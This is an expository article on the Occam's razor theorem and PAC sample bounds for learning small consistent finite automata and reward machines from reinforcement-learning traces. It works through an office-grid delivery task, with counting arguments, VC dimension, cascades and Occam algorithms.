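# The Occam's razor theorem and sample bounds for learning small consistent automata

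## Traces, automata and the promise of a PAC guarantee

The Occam's razor theorem is a result in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, whose maxim was to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth gave the maxim a mathematical form in *Occam's razor* (1987), which showed that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest explanation of past observations is also a method for learning to predict new ones.

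Finite automata are among the simplest explanations to which the theorem applies. An automaton has finitely many states, reads a sequence of events one at a time and produces an output as it goes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, infer small automata from records of an agent's attempts at a task. The agent then uses the automaton as its description of the task. This only makes sense if an automaton that fits the recorded attempts will also fit new ones. A small task is enough to show how to calculate the number of records needed to justify that assumption.

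### The delivery task

A common test world in this field is the office grid, the running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. Some squares hold a coffee machine, mail, an office or a decoration, and the agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The delivery task is to fetch coffee and then reach the office without stepping on a decoration.

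An *event* is what the agent detects at a step. The delivery task has five events (coffee, mail, office, decoration, nothing), and exactly one occurs at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition lets several events hold at once, so every subset of events is a possible input. Their grid has eight kinds of event and therefore 256 possible inputs, compared with five here. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to a time limit. Its *trace* is the sequence of events, with the outcome ("done" or "not done") after each one.

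Four states are enough to get every outcome right. Each row below gives the next state for each event, and the last column gives the output when the automaton enters that row's state.

| State | coffee | mail | office | decoration | nothing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee | start | start | failed | start | not done |
| has coffee | has coffee | has coffee | done | failed | has coffee | not done |
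| done | done | done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | not done |

A machine of this kind is a *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA. "Deterministic" means that each pair of state and event has exactly one next state. A DFA accepts or rejects a sequence. Here "done" is the only accepting state, and the output "done" means the automaton accepts the events so far. In the original grid the episode stops at a delivery or a broken decoration, but in the delivery example it continues until the time limit, and the last two rows of the table loop.

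Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe an agent that steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and walks two squares down to the office. The events are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The automaton stays in *start* for the first event, moves to *has coffee* on the second, stays there for the next two, and moves to *done* on the last. It outputs "not done" four times and then "done". If the events are instead coffee, decoration, office, the automaton moves to *has coffee*, then to *failed*, and stays there when the agent reaches the office, so all three outputs are "not done".

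The start and failed states have the same output, so an observer who sees only outcomes can tell them apart only if the agent goes on to fetch coffee and reach the office after breaking something. With two outputs, the learner has to work out from such later events that a failure is permanent. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) gives the learner more help by sorting whole traces into positive, negative and incomplete ones, and requiring the automaton to end in an accepting state, a rejecting state or neither, respectively.

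### Why an agent would infer such a machine

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs a reward at each step. The delivery automaton becomes one if it outputs 1 on the step that enters the done state and 0 on every other step. The sequence of outcomes and the sequence of rewards determine each other, so a learner can work from either.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the current situation and the latest action. The delivery task breaks that assumption. An agent that steps onto the office square earns 1 if it has coffee and has broken nothing, and 0 otherwise, yet its position on the grid is the same in both cases. Such a reward is called *non-Markovian*. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only on request. If the robot does not take history into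 account, it may learn never to make coffee, or always to make it, regardless of requests, depending on how often requests come and how much effort coffee takes.

The automaton supplies the missing memory. If the agent tracks the automaton's state as well as its own position, the pair (office square, has coffee) differs from (office square, start), and reward again depends only on the current situation. Ordinary learning algorithms then apply. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that infers its own reward machine. On four tasks in an office world, it converged to the best policy (rule for choosing actions) within 150,000 training steps. A standard learner with a record of which events had occurred, but not of their order, reached 60 percent of the optimal average reward within 200,000 steps.

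A designer who knows the task can write the machine by hand. Xu and colleagues consider this knowledge unrealistic in many practical situations, because a task's structure is often implicit. The agent then has only its traces to work from.

### Many automata fit the same traces

The *target* is the automaton, unknown to the learner, that produces the labels. In the delivery example, it is the four-state machine above. The learner has a *sample*, which is a finite set of traces, and an automaton is *consistent* with the sample if it agrees with every label in it. A single wrong output at any step of any trace makes an automaton inconsistent.

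Suppose the sample consists of the two traces above. The target is consistent with both, and so is a three-state automaton for a milder task, in which stepping on a decoration only spills the coffee and the agent may fetch another. A different three-state automaton, also consistent with both traces, has no coffee rule and outputs "done" when the agent reaches the office without first stepping on a decoration.

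A lookup table of the sample is also an automaton. It has one state for each prefix of a recorded trace, with the states joined in the order of the events and each state given the label from the record. Gaon and Brafman describe this construction, usually called a *prefix tree acceptor*. The two traces yield nine such states, counting the empty prefix. A tenth state catches every unrecorded sequence and always outputs "not done". The table below shows the output of each of the four automata after the last event of three new traces.

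| Automaton | States | coffee, office | mail, office | coffee, decoration, coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | done | not done | not done |
| Spilled coffee | 3 | done | not done | done |
| No coffee rule | 3 | done | done | not done |
| Lookup table | 10 | not done | not done | not done |

Each of the three rivals fits the sample perfectly and gets one of the new traces wrong. There are infinitely many others, since anyone can alter the target's output after some long sequence that the sample does not contain. More traces eliminate particular rivals, but the lookup table can always be given more states to fit them. With five events there are about 95 trillion sequences of length 20, and no realistic sample covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani make the same point in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. They note that a learner can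 always store its examples in a table and answer "no" to everything else, but nobody would expect the table to predict anything.

Agreement with the data therefore does not guarantee correct predictions on new traces, and the learner needs a further rule for choosing an automaton. The usual rule is to choose a *minimal consistent automaton*, which is a consistent automaton with the fewest states. In the two-trace sample the minimum is three. The event office leads to "done" in one trace and to "not done" in the other, so the automaton must have been in two different states beforehand, both with the output "not done", and it needs a third state for "done". Two traces are too few to identify the target, since the minimal automaton is not unique and neither of the three-state machines in the table is the target. Xu and colleagues describe the preference for few states as an Occam's razor strategy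 and use it to prove that their agent finds an optimal policy in the limit of endless exploration, though they also note that finding the smallest machine is computationally hard. Because their result concerns the limit, it does not give a number of traces after which a learner may stop.

A minimal consistent automaton never has more states than the target, because the target is itself consistent with every sample it labels. If the target has four states, the learner's output has at most four, regardless of the number or length of the traces, whereas a lookup table can keep growing with the sample.

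### One episode is one example

The sample size depends on what counts as an example. The steps of an episode depend on one another, so the 2,000 labelled steps in a hundred episodes of 20 steps are not 2,000 independent examples. If the agent moves onto a decoration at its second step, the remaining 18 outcomes are all "not done", and the learner gets far less information from them than from 18 fresh attempts.

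Traces from separate episodes, by contrast, are independent draws from one distribution (*i.i.d.*, or independent and identically distributed) if the environment resets each time and the agent follows the same policy throughout. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) treat a whole episode of reinforcement learning as the counterpart of a single example in supervised learning. They add that the match is imperfect, since an agent that updates its policy also changes the distribution of its episodes. For now, we assume that the policy stays fixed.

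Counting 20 steps as one example is sometimes too strict. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied linear regression on independent sequences whose steps depend on each other. Once the number of sequences exceeds roughly the dimension of the data, the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate as if every step were an independent example. They proved that the rate can be worse with fewer sequences. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) infers the energy function of a physical system from its motion. One of its experiments held the total at 400 observations and compared 400 trajectories of one observation each with fewer, longer ones, down to 25 trajectories of 16. Extra observations along a trajectory did not bring the same statistical benefit as independent trajectories.

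The favourable result for regression depends on conditions that keep each sequence informative, and an automaton stuck in the failed state does not meet them. Counting episodes is the cautious choice, and it requires no assumption about what happens inside them. Success must then also be measured per episode. The *error* of a learned automaton is the probability that it gets at least one label wrong on a fresh trace from the stated distribution. This measure is demanding for long episodes because a single wrong label makes the whole trace count as an error.

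### What the guarantee promises

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the standard for successful learning known as *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the setting. Examples come from an unknown distribution, which can be any distribution, and their labels come from a target in a class that the learner knows in advance. The learner draws m independent labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis from its *hypothesis class*, the set of automata it can choose from, which is fixed before it sees the data. For the delivery task, a natural hypothesis class is the set of all automata with at most four states over the five events.

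Two small numbers then define success. The first, ε, is the largest error the user will tolerate, and the second, δ, is the largest acceptable probability that the learner misses that mark. The delivery example uses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so the guarantee reads

Pr[ error of the learned automaton ≤ 0.05 ] ≥ 0.99,

where the probability is over the draw of the sample. If many teams each collected their own m traces and ran the same learner, at least 99 in 100 of them could expect an automaton that labels at least 95 percent of new traces without a single mistake. The 0.99 describes the procedure. Any one team's automaton has some definite error, and the team does not know whether it is among the unlucky ones.

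Servedio explains why neither number can be zero. To find an exactly correct hypothesis, the learner may need to see every possible case, including very rare ones, so some error has to be allowed. Even an approximately correct hypothesis is never certain, because the sample may be unrepresentative. For example, a sample of delivery traces might by bad luck contain no broken decoration. The user can make both numbers as small as they like by using more examples.

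The guarantee also applies only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The labels must also come from the target. Parac and colleagues point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection of events. Rewards can be noisy too, and according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a machine that fits every noisy trace will tend to be impractically large.

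Within these limits, we can ask two questions about a small consistent automaton. The first is whether it will predict new traces, and how large m must be for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The second is whether an automaton that accurately predicts new traces also describes the right task.

The delivery example gives a reason to keep the questions separate. A three-state automaton that has the coffee rule but no decoration rule treats the task as done once the agent has fetched coffee and then reached the office. It is wrong only on traces in which the agent steps on a decoration and still gets coffee to the office within the episode. If 2 traces in 100 are of this kind, a sample of 100 traces contains none of them with probability 0.98 to the power 100, about 13 percent. In that case, a learner that looks for the fewest states will not choose the four-state target, because a smaller automaton fits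 the sample. If it chooses this one, the error is 0.02, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. But an agent that plans its route with this automaton has no reason to avoid decorations. Where the shortest way to the office crosses one, the agent will take it every time, so traces that made up 2 percent of the distribution that the sample came from become the agent's normal behaviour.

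## Counting automata: why a small consistent one predicts well

A consistent automaton predicts badly when the sample misses the traces on which the automaton fails. For any one automaton, the probability of such a miss shrinks with every further trace, and there are only finitely many automata with four states. We can therefore calculate a number of traces after which every consistent four-state automaton is probably a good predictor.

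### From one bad automaton to all of them

Let H be the hypothesis class, here all automata with at most four states over the five events, and let |H| be its size. An automaton is *bad* if its error is above ε. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues prove in a few lines that a large enough sample probably rules out every bad automaton in H. They credit the result to their 1987 paper and to earlier work by Vladimir Vapnik.

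A bad automaton chosen before the data are collected labels a fresh trace correctly with probability less than 1−ε. This follows from the definition of error, provided the sample comes from the distribution on which error is measured and its labels come from the target.

The probability that the same automaton survives m traces is then at most

(1−ε)^m.

Multiplying the probabilities requires the traces to be independent. If the agent's second episode were a copy of its first, any automaton that passed the first trace would also pass the second, so the second would not rule out any more automata. With ε = 0.05, a bad automaton passes 100 independent traces with probability at most 0.6 percent.

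This is not yet a guarantee for the learner, because the learner chooses its automaton after seeing the traces. Among trillions of bad automata some will pass 100 traces by luck, and a learner that searches for consistent automata may well find one of them. The proof therefore has to cover all bad automata at once. It uses the *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities:

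Pr[ some bad automaton in H is consistent with the sample ] ≤ |H| · (1−ε)^m.

The automata need not be independent of one another for this step. Two nearly identical automata tend to survive or fail together, and the sum then counts the same piece of luck twice, which makes the bound looser but still correct. However, H must be fixed in advance, since the sum runs over a list of automata that cannot depend on the traces. (The list may grow with the number of traces, which the full Occam theorem exploits.)

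Since 1−ε ≤ e^(−ε), the right-hand side is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With this many traces, the probability is at least 1−δ that every consistent automaton in H has an error of at most ε. If the target has at most four states, a minimal consistent automaton is always in H, and the proof uses minimality only to establish this. Any consistent automaton with at most four states has the same guarantee, even if a smaller one exists.

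### Counting tables

To specify a four-state automaton, one fills in a table like the one for the delivery task. It has a row for each of the n = 4 states and a column for each of the k = 5 events. Each of the 20 entries names one of four next states, and each state has one of two outputs. With the first row fixed as the start, the number of tables is

n^(kn) · 2^n = 4^20 · 2^4 = 2^44,

or about 17.6 trillion. Automata with fewer states are included, because a table may contain rows that no sequence of events reaches. The natural logarithm of 2^44 is 30.50, and ln(1/0.01) is 4.61, so

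m ≥ (30.50 + 4.61) / 0.05 = 702.1,

and 703 episodes are enough.

The number of episodes is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the class size. Doubling the number of automata adds ln 2/0.05, or about 14 episodes. The 44 doublings in 2^44 account for 610 episodes, and 99 percent confidence accounts for the other 92. Raising confidence by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 46 episodes. Greater accuracy requires many more, since reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 while keeping δ at 0.01 raises the total to 3,511.

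With 100 episodes, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.35. If we keep (1−ε)^m instead of replacing it with the exponential in the last step of the proof, the bound on the probability of failure is still above 1 at 594 episodes, where it gives no information. It falls below 1 percent at 685 episodes, so the replacement raises the required sample by 18 episodes.

If the three-state automaton with the coffee rule but no decoration rule is wrong on 2 percent of traces, its chance of fitting all 703 sampled traces is below one in a million, compared with 13 percent for 100 traces. If the agent breaks a decoration and still delivers coffee in only 1 trace in 1,000, the same automaton fits all 703 about half the time. The guarantee still holds, because an error of 0.001 is far below 0.05.

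### Removing the names of the states

The count of 2^44 is too high because it treats the names of the states as part of the machine. If the rows *done* and *failed* trade places, and every entry that refers to them changes accordingly, the table looks different but gives the same output on every trace. The start state is fixed and the other three can be named in 3! = 6 ways, which suggests dividing by (n−1)!:

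number of distinct behaviours ≤ 2^n · n^(kn) / (n−1)!

Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit (2002), in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, give this bound and credit the division to an observation by Robert Robinson. Behaviours that require fewer than n states need separate treatment because they have fewer state names to permute. Ishigami and Tani (1994), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*, pad the smaller machine with a chain of unreachable states, each leading to the next and the last leading to itself, so that no two are interchangeable. Every renaming then produces a different table, so each behaviour appears at least (n−1)! times in the full count.

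There is also a way to give each machine a standard name. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2006), in *Enumeration and Generation of Initially Connected Deterministic Finite Automata*, number the states in the order in which a breadth-first search from the start first reaches them, taking the events in a fixed order. For the delivery task, with events in the order coffee, mail, office, decoration, nothing, the start is 0, *has coffee* is 1, *failed* is 2 and *done* is 3. The transition table becomes the string

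10020 11321 22222 33333,

and all six versions of the table yield this same string. The standard name exists only when every state is reachable.

Dividing by 6 lowers the logarithm by 1.79 and the requirement by 36 episodes, from 703 to 667. A more exact count lowers the requirement only to 666. It uses a formula by Valery Liskovets and Robinson that counts the transition tables in which every state is reachable by subtracting those with unreachable states. For four states and five events, this gives about 2.81 trillion machines after accounting for renaming, compared with 2.93 trillion from the simple division.

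Some of these machines still behave alike, because a machine may have two equivalent states. Domaratzki and colleagues computed exact numbers for small cases. With three events and four states there are 26,659,656 distinct behaviours, while the simple bound gives about 44.7 million. For five events, *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) gives exact numbers only up to three states. The number for three states is 39,676,458, compared with 57,395,628 from the bound. Using this exact number would lower the requirement from 450 episodes to 443.

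Domaratzki and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of distinct behaviours for four states and five events. They start with an automaton that is minimal on one event and let the other events lead to any state. No two of the resulting machines behave alike. There are 30 minimal four-state machines on one event, and the transitions for the other four events can be filled in 4^16 ways, which gives at least 129 billion distinct behaviours. Even with the exact number, the formula would give at least 604 episodes. Any large reduction would have to come from a different argument or a smaller class of automata.

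### How the requirement changes with the class

The choice of inputs has a much larger effect than the naming of states. If the five events were propositions that could hold in any combination, the automaton would have k = 32 possible inputs and its table would have 128 entries instead of 20. Some of those entries would cover the agent detecting coffee, mail and a decoration on the same square, even if no square contains all three. A four-state learner would then need about 3,700 episodes. With the 256 inputs of Toro Icarte and colleagues' office grid, it would need more than 28,000.

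A reward machine can also attach its reward to each transition instead of each state, which makes it more general than the delivery automaton. With two possible rewards and 20 transitions, there are 4^20 · 2^20 = 2^60 machines, and 924 episodes are enough. The table below uses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Hypothesis class | Number of tables | Episodes | Episodes after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states, 5 events | 2^44 | 703 | 667 |
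| 4 states, 5 events, reward on each transition | 2^60 | 924 | 889 |
| 8 states, 5 events | 2^128 | 1,867 | 1,697 |
| 4 states, 32 inputs | 2^260 | 3,697 | 3,661 |
| 4 states, 256 inputs | 2^2052 | 28,539 | 28,504 |

A designer who knows that events are mutually exclusive should therefore build this into the hypothesis class before collecting data. In the delivery example, this reduces the number of episodes needed by about 3,000.

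### Why the length of an episode does not appear

None of these numbers depends on whether an episode lasts 20 steps or 2,000. The table of a four-state automaton has 20 entries however long the traces are, so |H| stays the same. The proof also uses the probability that a bad automaton makes no mistakes on a whole trace, which the definition of error puts below 1−ε for traces of any length.

A small error is harder to achieve on longer episodes. Suppose an automaton makes a mistake at each step with probability 1 in 400, independently of the other steps. Its error is 4.9 percent on episodes of 20 steps, which meets the tolerance of 0.05, but 39 percent on episodes of 200 steps.

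The bound's independence from trace length also relies on the class being finite. In *Automata Cascades*, Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022) let an automaton read raw inputs, such as video frames, through a function that turns each one into an event. If the learner must choose this function from an infinite class, such as neural networks, the proof can't count the functions, so it counts the different ways they can classify the inputs in the sample. A sample of m traces of length up to M contains up to m·M inputs, so a factor of log M enters the bound. The delivery example avoids this factor because its event detector is given.

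### Is counting wasteful?

The union bound adds a separate failure probability for each automaton, although many automata differ only on rare traces. For some hypothesis classes, this makes the sample bound much larger than necessary. Blumer and colleagues give the example of rules that separate the corners of an n-dimensional cube with a hyperplane. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) such rules, so the counting argument gives a sample size that grows with n², while a finer argument gives one that grows with n.

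The finer argument measures a class by its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. Each sequence has one label, accept or reject. A class *shatters* a set of sequences if, for every way of labelling them, some automaton in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A class that shatters d sequences contains at least 2^d different automata, one for each labelling, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. For the delivery class, log₂ of the count after renaming is 41.4, so the VC dimension is at most 41. If it were far below 41, counting would overestimate the number of examples needed.

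For automata it is close to the ceiling. Ishigami and Tani proved that for any fixed number of events k ≥ 2, the VC dimension of automata with at most n states is

(k−1+o(1)) · n · log₂ n,

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. Their upper bound is the count after renaming. Its logarithm is

log₂( 2^n · n^(kn) / (n−1)! ) = n + kn·log₂ n − log₂ (n−1)!

By Stirling's approximation, log₂ (n−1)! equals n·log₂ n up to terms of order n. Subtracting it changes the factor k to k−1, leaving (k−1)·n·log₂ n plus terms of order n. Dividing by (n−1)! saved only 36 episodes in the delivery example, but it is needed to get the leading term exactly right. The lower-order terms still matter at n = 4, where the leading term is 32 and the full logarithm is 41.4.

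For the lower bound, Ishigami and Tani build a set of sequences of nearly this size and show how to shatter it. Most of the states form a tree, and the opening events of a sequence select one of its many branches. The remaining states, about n/log₂ n of them, store bit patterns. Repeating one particular event reads out a pattern bit by bit, as a series of accepting and rejecting states. Of the kn transitions, about n connect the tree. Each of the other (k−1)n can point to any stored pattern, and so can encode roughly log₂ n freely chosen labels. An automaton can therefore memorise about as many arbitrary labels as one would expect from the size of its table.

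VC dimension also gives a lower limit on the sample size. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, any learner for a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2 needs at least

(d−1) / (32ε)

examples in the worst case. The limit holds whatever the learner's computing power and even if it may output hypotheses from outside the class. The proof takes d sequences that the class shatters. It gives one of them probability 1−8ε and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the others. With too few examples, the learner has probably seen no more than half of these rarer sequences. Its sample reveals nothing about the rest, because the class contains an automaton for every way of labelling them, and on average it gets half of the unseen ones wrong.

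For large automata, the logarithm of the number of automata and the VC dimension both grow as (k−1)·n·log n, so the upper and lower bounds on the sample size differ only by a constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues state this as a general principle for any class whose log size is proportional to its VC dimension. If the class contains all n-state automata and the distribution is arbitrary, no better analysis or learner can make the required sample size grow more slowly with the number of states.

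The constant factor is large at the scale of the delivery task. Even if the VC dimension were 41, the lower limit would be 25 examples, or about 67 with Devroye and Lugosi's (1995) improvement by a factor of 8/3. The limit also assumes one label per sequence, so it does not carry over directly to a learner that sees the outcome after every event and gets more information from each trace.

A simpler argument from Blumer and colleagues gives a better lower limit. Suppose that slightly more than 5 percent of the traces are "mail, office" and the rest are "coffee, office". The target may be either the delivery automaton or the one with no coffee rule, which differ only on the rarer trace. A learner that has seen only the common trace cannot tell which is the target, and if it makes no random choices, its answer has an error above 0.05 for at least one of them. After 89 episodes, the probability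 of having seen only the common trace is still slightly above 1 percent, so at least 90 are necessary. The renamed count combined with the exact factor (1−ε)^m shows that 650 are enough, so the worst-case requirement is between 90 and 650 episodes.

For small automata, the VC dimension gives a looser upper bound than counting does. According to Blumer and colleagues, the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) is a sufficient sample size. With d = 41 this is more than 52,000 episodes. Even a class of VC dimension 1 would need 1,284 by this formula, nearly twice what counting gives for the whole delivery class. The VC bound is useful for infinite classes, and for classes such as the flat separators, where the count is much larger than the dimension would suggest.

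### Smaller classes and cascades

If counting is nearly the best possible method for the class of all n-state automata, a learner can get by with fewer episodes only if it starts from a smaller class. *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States* (Ishigami and Tani, 1993) shows that some restrictions make a large difference: the VC dimension is only (1+o(1))·n for *commutative* automata, whose verdict depends on how often each event occurred and not on the order. Commutative automata can't represent the delivery task, because coffee has to come before the office.

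Enlarging the class instead raises its VC dimension. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several next states for the same state and event, and it accepts a sequence if any possible path ends in an accepting state. *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length* (Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues, 2021) quotes Ishigami and Tani's result that the VC dimension for n states and k events is between (k−1)n² and kn². With four states and five events, that is between 64 and 80, compared with at most 41 for deterministic automata.

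Cascades are a more flexible restriction. A *cascade* is a row of small automata in which each component reads the current event and the outputs of all the components before it. One simple component is the *flip-flop*, which stores one bit and can set it, reset it or leave it unchanged. A cascade is specified by its components, so the number of possible cascades is at most the product of the number of options for each component. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of components, even though the number of states in the equivalent single automaton can double with each component added.

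In the example game in Ronca and colleagues' paper, an agent has to collect either steel or all of wood, iron and fire, in any order, and then use a factory. A single automaton needs a state for each relevant subset of the materials collected, while a cascade uses one flip-flop for each material and one for the factory. For tasks of this kind with d parts, Ronca and colleagues show that the sample size for cascades grows at most as d², while the number of states in the smallest single automaton grows at least as fast as 2^d. Their bound has ε² in the denominator because they allow the target to lie outside the class. If the target is in the class, the formula ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε also applies to their count. With ten parts, it gives about 5,600 episodes at the usual ε and δ, compared with about 1.45 million for the class of all automata with 2^10 states over 11 events.

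The delivery task also fits this pattern. Coffee sets one flip-flop and a decoration sets a second. The office sets a third if the first is on and the second is off, and the third flip-flop's bit is the output. If each component may respond in any way to the event and the earlier bits, the three flip-flops have 3^5, 3^10 and 3^20 possible input functions, which gives 3^35 combinations. The requirement is then 862 episodes, compared with 703 for four-state automata, so splitting the machine into components does not by itself reduce the requirement here.

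The reduction in episodes comes from limiting what each component can respond to. Suppose each of the first two flip-flops is set by a single event and never reset. The third is also set by a single event, but only when the earlier bits meet a condition, which can require each bit to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. There are 5 choices for each of the first two components and 5 · 3² = 45 for the third, which makes 1,125 cascades. The formula then gives 233 episodes, about a third of the original number.

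The designer must choose this restriction before seeing any data, and it may be wrong. In the milder task, where stepping on a decoration only spills the coffee, the first bit has to be reset each time the agent steps on a decoration, and none of the 1,125 cascades can do that. If this task were the target, the learner would find no consistent cascade for some samples, although a three-state automaton fits every trace.

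## Hypotheses that compress the data: the Occam's razor theorem

The 703-episode figure applies to a learner that returns an automaton with at most four states, as a minimal learner does on the delivery task. But finding the smallest automaton can take too much computing to be practical. A faster learner may return a larger automaton, and the automaton may keep growing as the learner gets more traces to fit.

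The theorem in the 1987 paper *Occam's Razor* covers such learners because the hypothesis only has to be nearly minimum. In their 1989 paper, Blumer and colleagues describe this as settling for "simpler rather than simplest" hypotheses. The hypothesis must still be much shorter than the data it explains.

### What counts as nearly minimum

Size here means the number of bits in a description. The delivery automaton's table has 20 entries of two bits each and four output bits, so its size is 44. An *Occam algorithm* is an efficient learner that takes any m examples labelled by a target of size s and outputs a consistent hypothesis of size at most

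p(s) · m^β,

where p is a polynomial and β is a constant with 0 ≤ β < 1. Kearns and Vazirani let the limit grow polynomially with the length of the examples as well. The factor p(s) allows the output to be, for example, the square of the target's size. The factor m^β allows it to grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly than the sample does.

An Occam algorithm must compress every sample that the target could have labelled, even one chosen adversarially, so its definition involves no probability distribution. The theorem is that such an algorithm is an efficient PAC learner when the examples are independent.

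### Deriving the sample size

The learner's output depends on the sample, but for a given m the list of possible outputs does not. Before collecting any traces, one could write down every hypothesis of at most p(s)·m^β bits. There are at most 2^(p(s)·m^β) of them, if shorter descriptions are padded to full length. The counting argument applies to this list and gives

εm ≥ p(s)·m^β·ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

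The number of examples now appears on both sides. The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side grows more slowly, so a large enough m always satisfies the inequality. To get an explicit formula, we can require each term on the right to be at most half of εm. For the first term this means

m^(1−β) ≥ 2 ln 2 · p(s) / ε,

and taking the root produces the exponent 1/(1−β):

m ≥ max{ (2/ε)·ln(1/δ), ( 2 ln 2 · p(s) / ε )^(1/(1−β)) }.

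Li, Tromp and Vitányi state the theorem with these constants in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*. The table below shows how β affects the required sample size when p(s) = 44, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. It gives the direct solution of the inequality and the simpler formula, which overestimates the required sample size by a factor of up to 2^(1/(1−β)).

| β | Episodes, direct solution | Episodes, formula |
|---|---|---|
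| 0 | 703 | 1,220 |
| 1/2 | about 372,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 3/4 | about 138 billion | about 2.2 trillion |
| 9/10 | about 7 × 10^27 | about 7 × 10^30 |

As β approaches 1, the exponent tends to infinity. Kearns and Vazirani connect this with the intuition that a hypothesis loses its predictive power as its length approaches that of the data. The inequality also shows how much compression is necessary. It allows at most ε/ln 2 = 0.072 bits of description per episode, or one bit for every 14 episodes. If the output takes a fixed number of bits per episode above 0.072, collecting more episodes never satisfies the inequality.

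The hypothesis's length in bits is compared with the number of traces, not the number of outcomes in them, because each episode is one example. A learner that summarises 20-step traces in two bits each has compressed the outcomes tenfold, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its predictions.

A *weak* learner only has to achieve an error slightly below one half, and only with some small probability. *Some Weak Learning Results* (Helmbold and Warmuth, 1992) shows that, for m examples with one label each, a learner that picks a consistent hypothesis from at most 2^(m−1/q(m)) candidates, where q is a polynomial, is a weak learner. This compresses the labels by only a fraction of a bit. With 2^(m+1) − 2 candidates, weak learning is no longer guaranteed, since about m bits are enough to write down the labels. Earlier work by Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund showed how to build an accurate learner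 from any efficient weak one, so even this much compression is useful when a learner can achieve it efficiently.

### Why a tree of stored traces fails

Building a prefix tree acceptor is quick and always gives a hypothesis consistent with the sample, so it fails to be an Occam algorithm only because the tree is too large. If m traces of 20 events are all different, each ends in its own leaf, so the tree has more than m states. Each state needs at least one bit for its output, so the tree's description has more than m bits. With ε = 0.05, the inequality would require 0.05m to be larger than 0.69m, which is false for every m.

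If the five events are equally likely at every step, the tree has about 11,700 states after 703 episodes. Nearly all prefixes of seven or more events occur only once, so each further trace adds about 14 states. The tree stops growing only when it contains every sequence of 20 events, and by then it has 119 trillion states. That number is exponential in the length of the traces, and the definition allows only polynomial growth.

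The tree could still predict well for an agent whose policy produces only a few dozen different traces, because the sample would soon contain nearly all of them. But this would depend on the agent's distribution, and an Occam algorithm must compress the data whatever the distribution.

### Larger automata for the delivery task

Suppose a learner guarantees an automaton with at most the square of the target's number of states. For the delivery task this means 16 states, and the number of tables is

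16^80 · 2^16 = 2^336.

The requirement is then (232.90 + 4.61)/0.05, or 4,751 episodes, about seven times the 703 required for a learner that returns at most four states. The requirement is higher because the learner's class is larger, even if the automaton it returns has only five states. Counting automata that differ only in the names of their states as one reduces the requirement to 4,193.

For other kinds of hypotheses, efficient learners often come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum size. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning a union of rectangles from positive and negative points in the plane. Finding the smallest number of rectangles is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. A greedy method repeatedly picks the rectangle that covers the most remaining positive points and no negative ones. If s rectangles are enough, it uses at most s·ln m + 1. A comparable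 learner for the delivery task would return an automaton with up to 4·ln m states, which is 38 states at the required sample size of about 14,400 episodes.

A learner that returns up to 4√m states needs far more. At 703 episodes it may return 106 states, whose table takes about 5.2 bits per episode, while the theorem allows 0.072. At a million episodes the figure is down to 0.24 bits. A table with N states takes 5N·log₂ N + N bits, so the exact requirement is the solution of

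0.05·m = (5N·log₂ N + N)·ln 2 + 4.61, with N = 4√m,

which is about 15.4 million episodes.

| Most states the learner may return | Value at the required sample size | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 703 |
| 16 | 16 | 4,751 |
| 4·ln m | 38 | about 14,400 |
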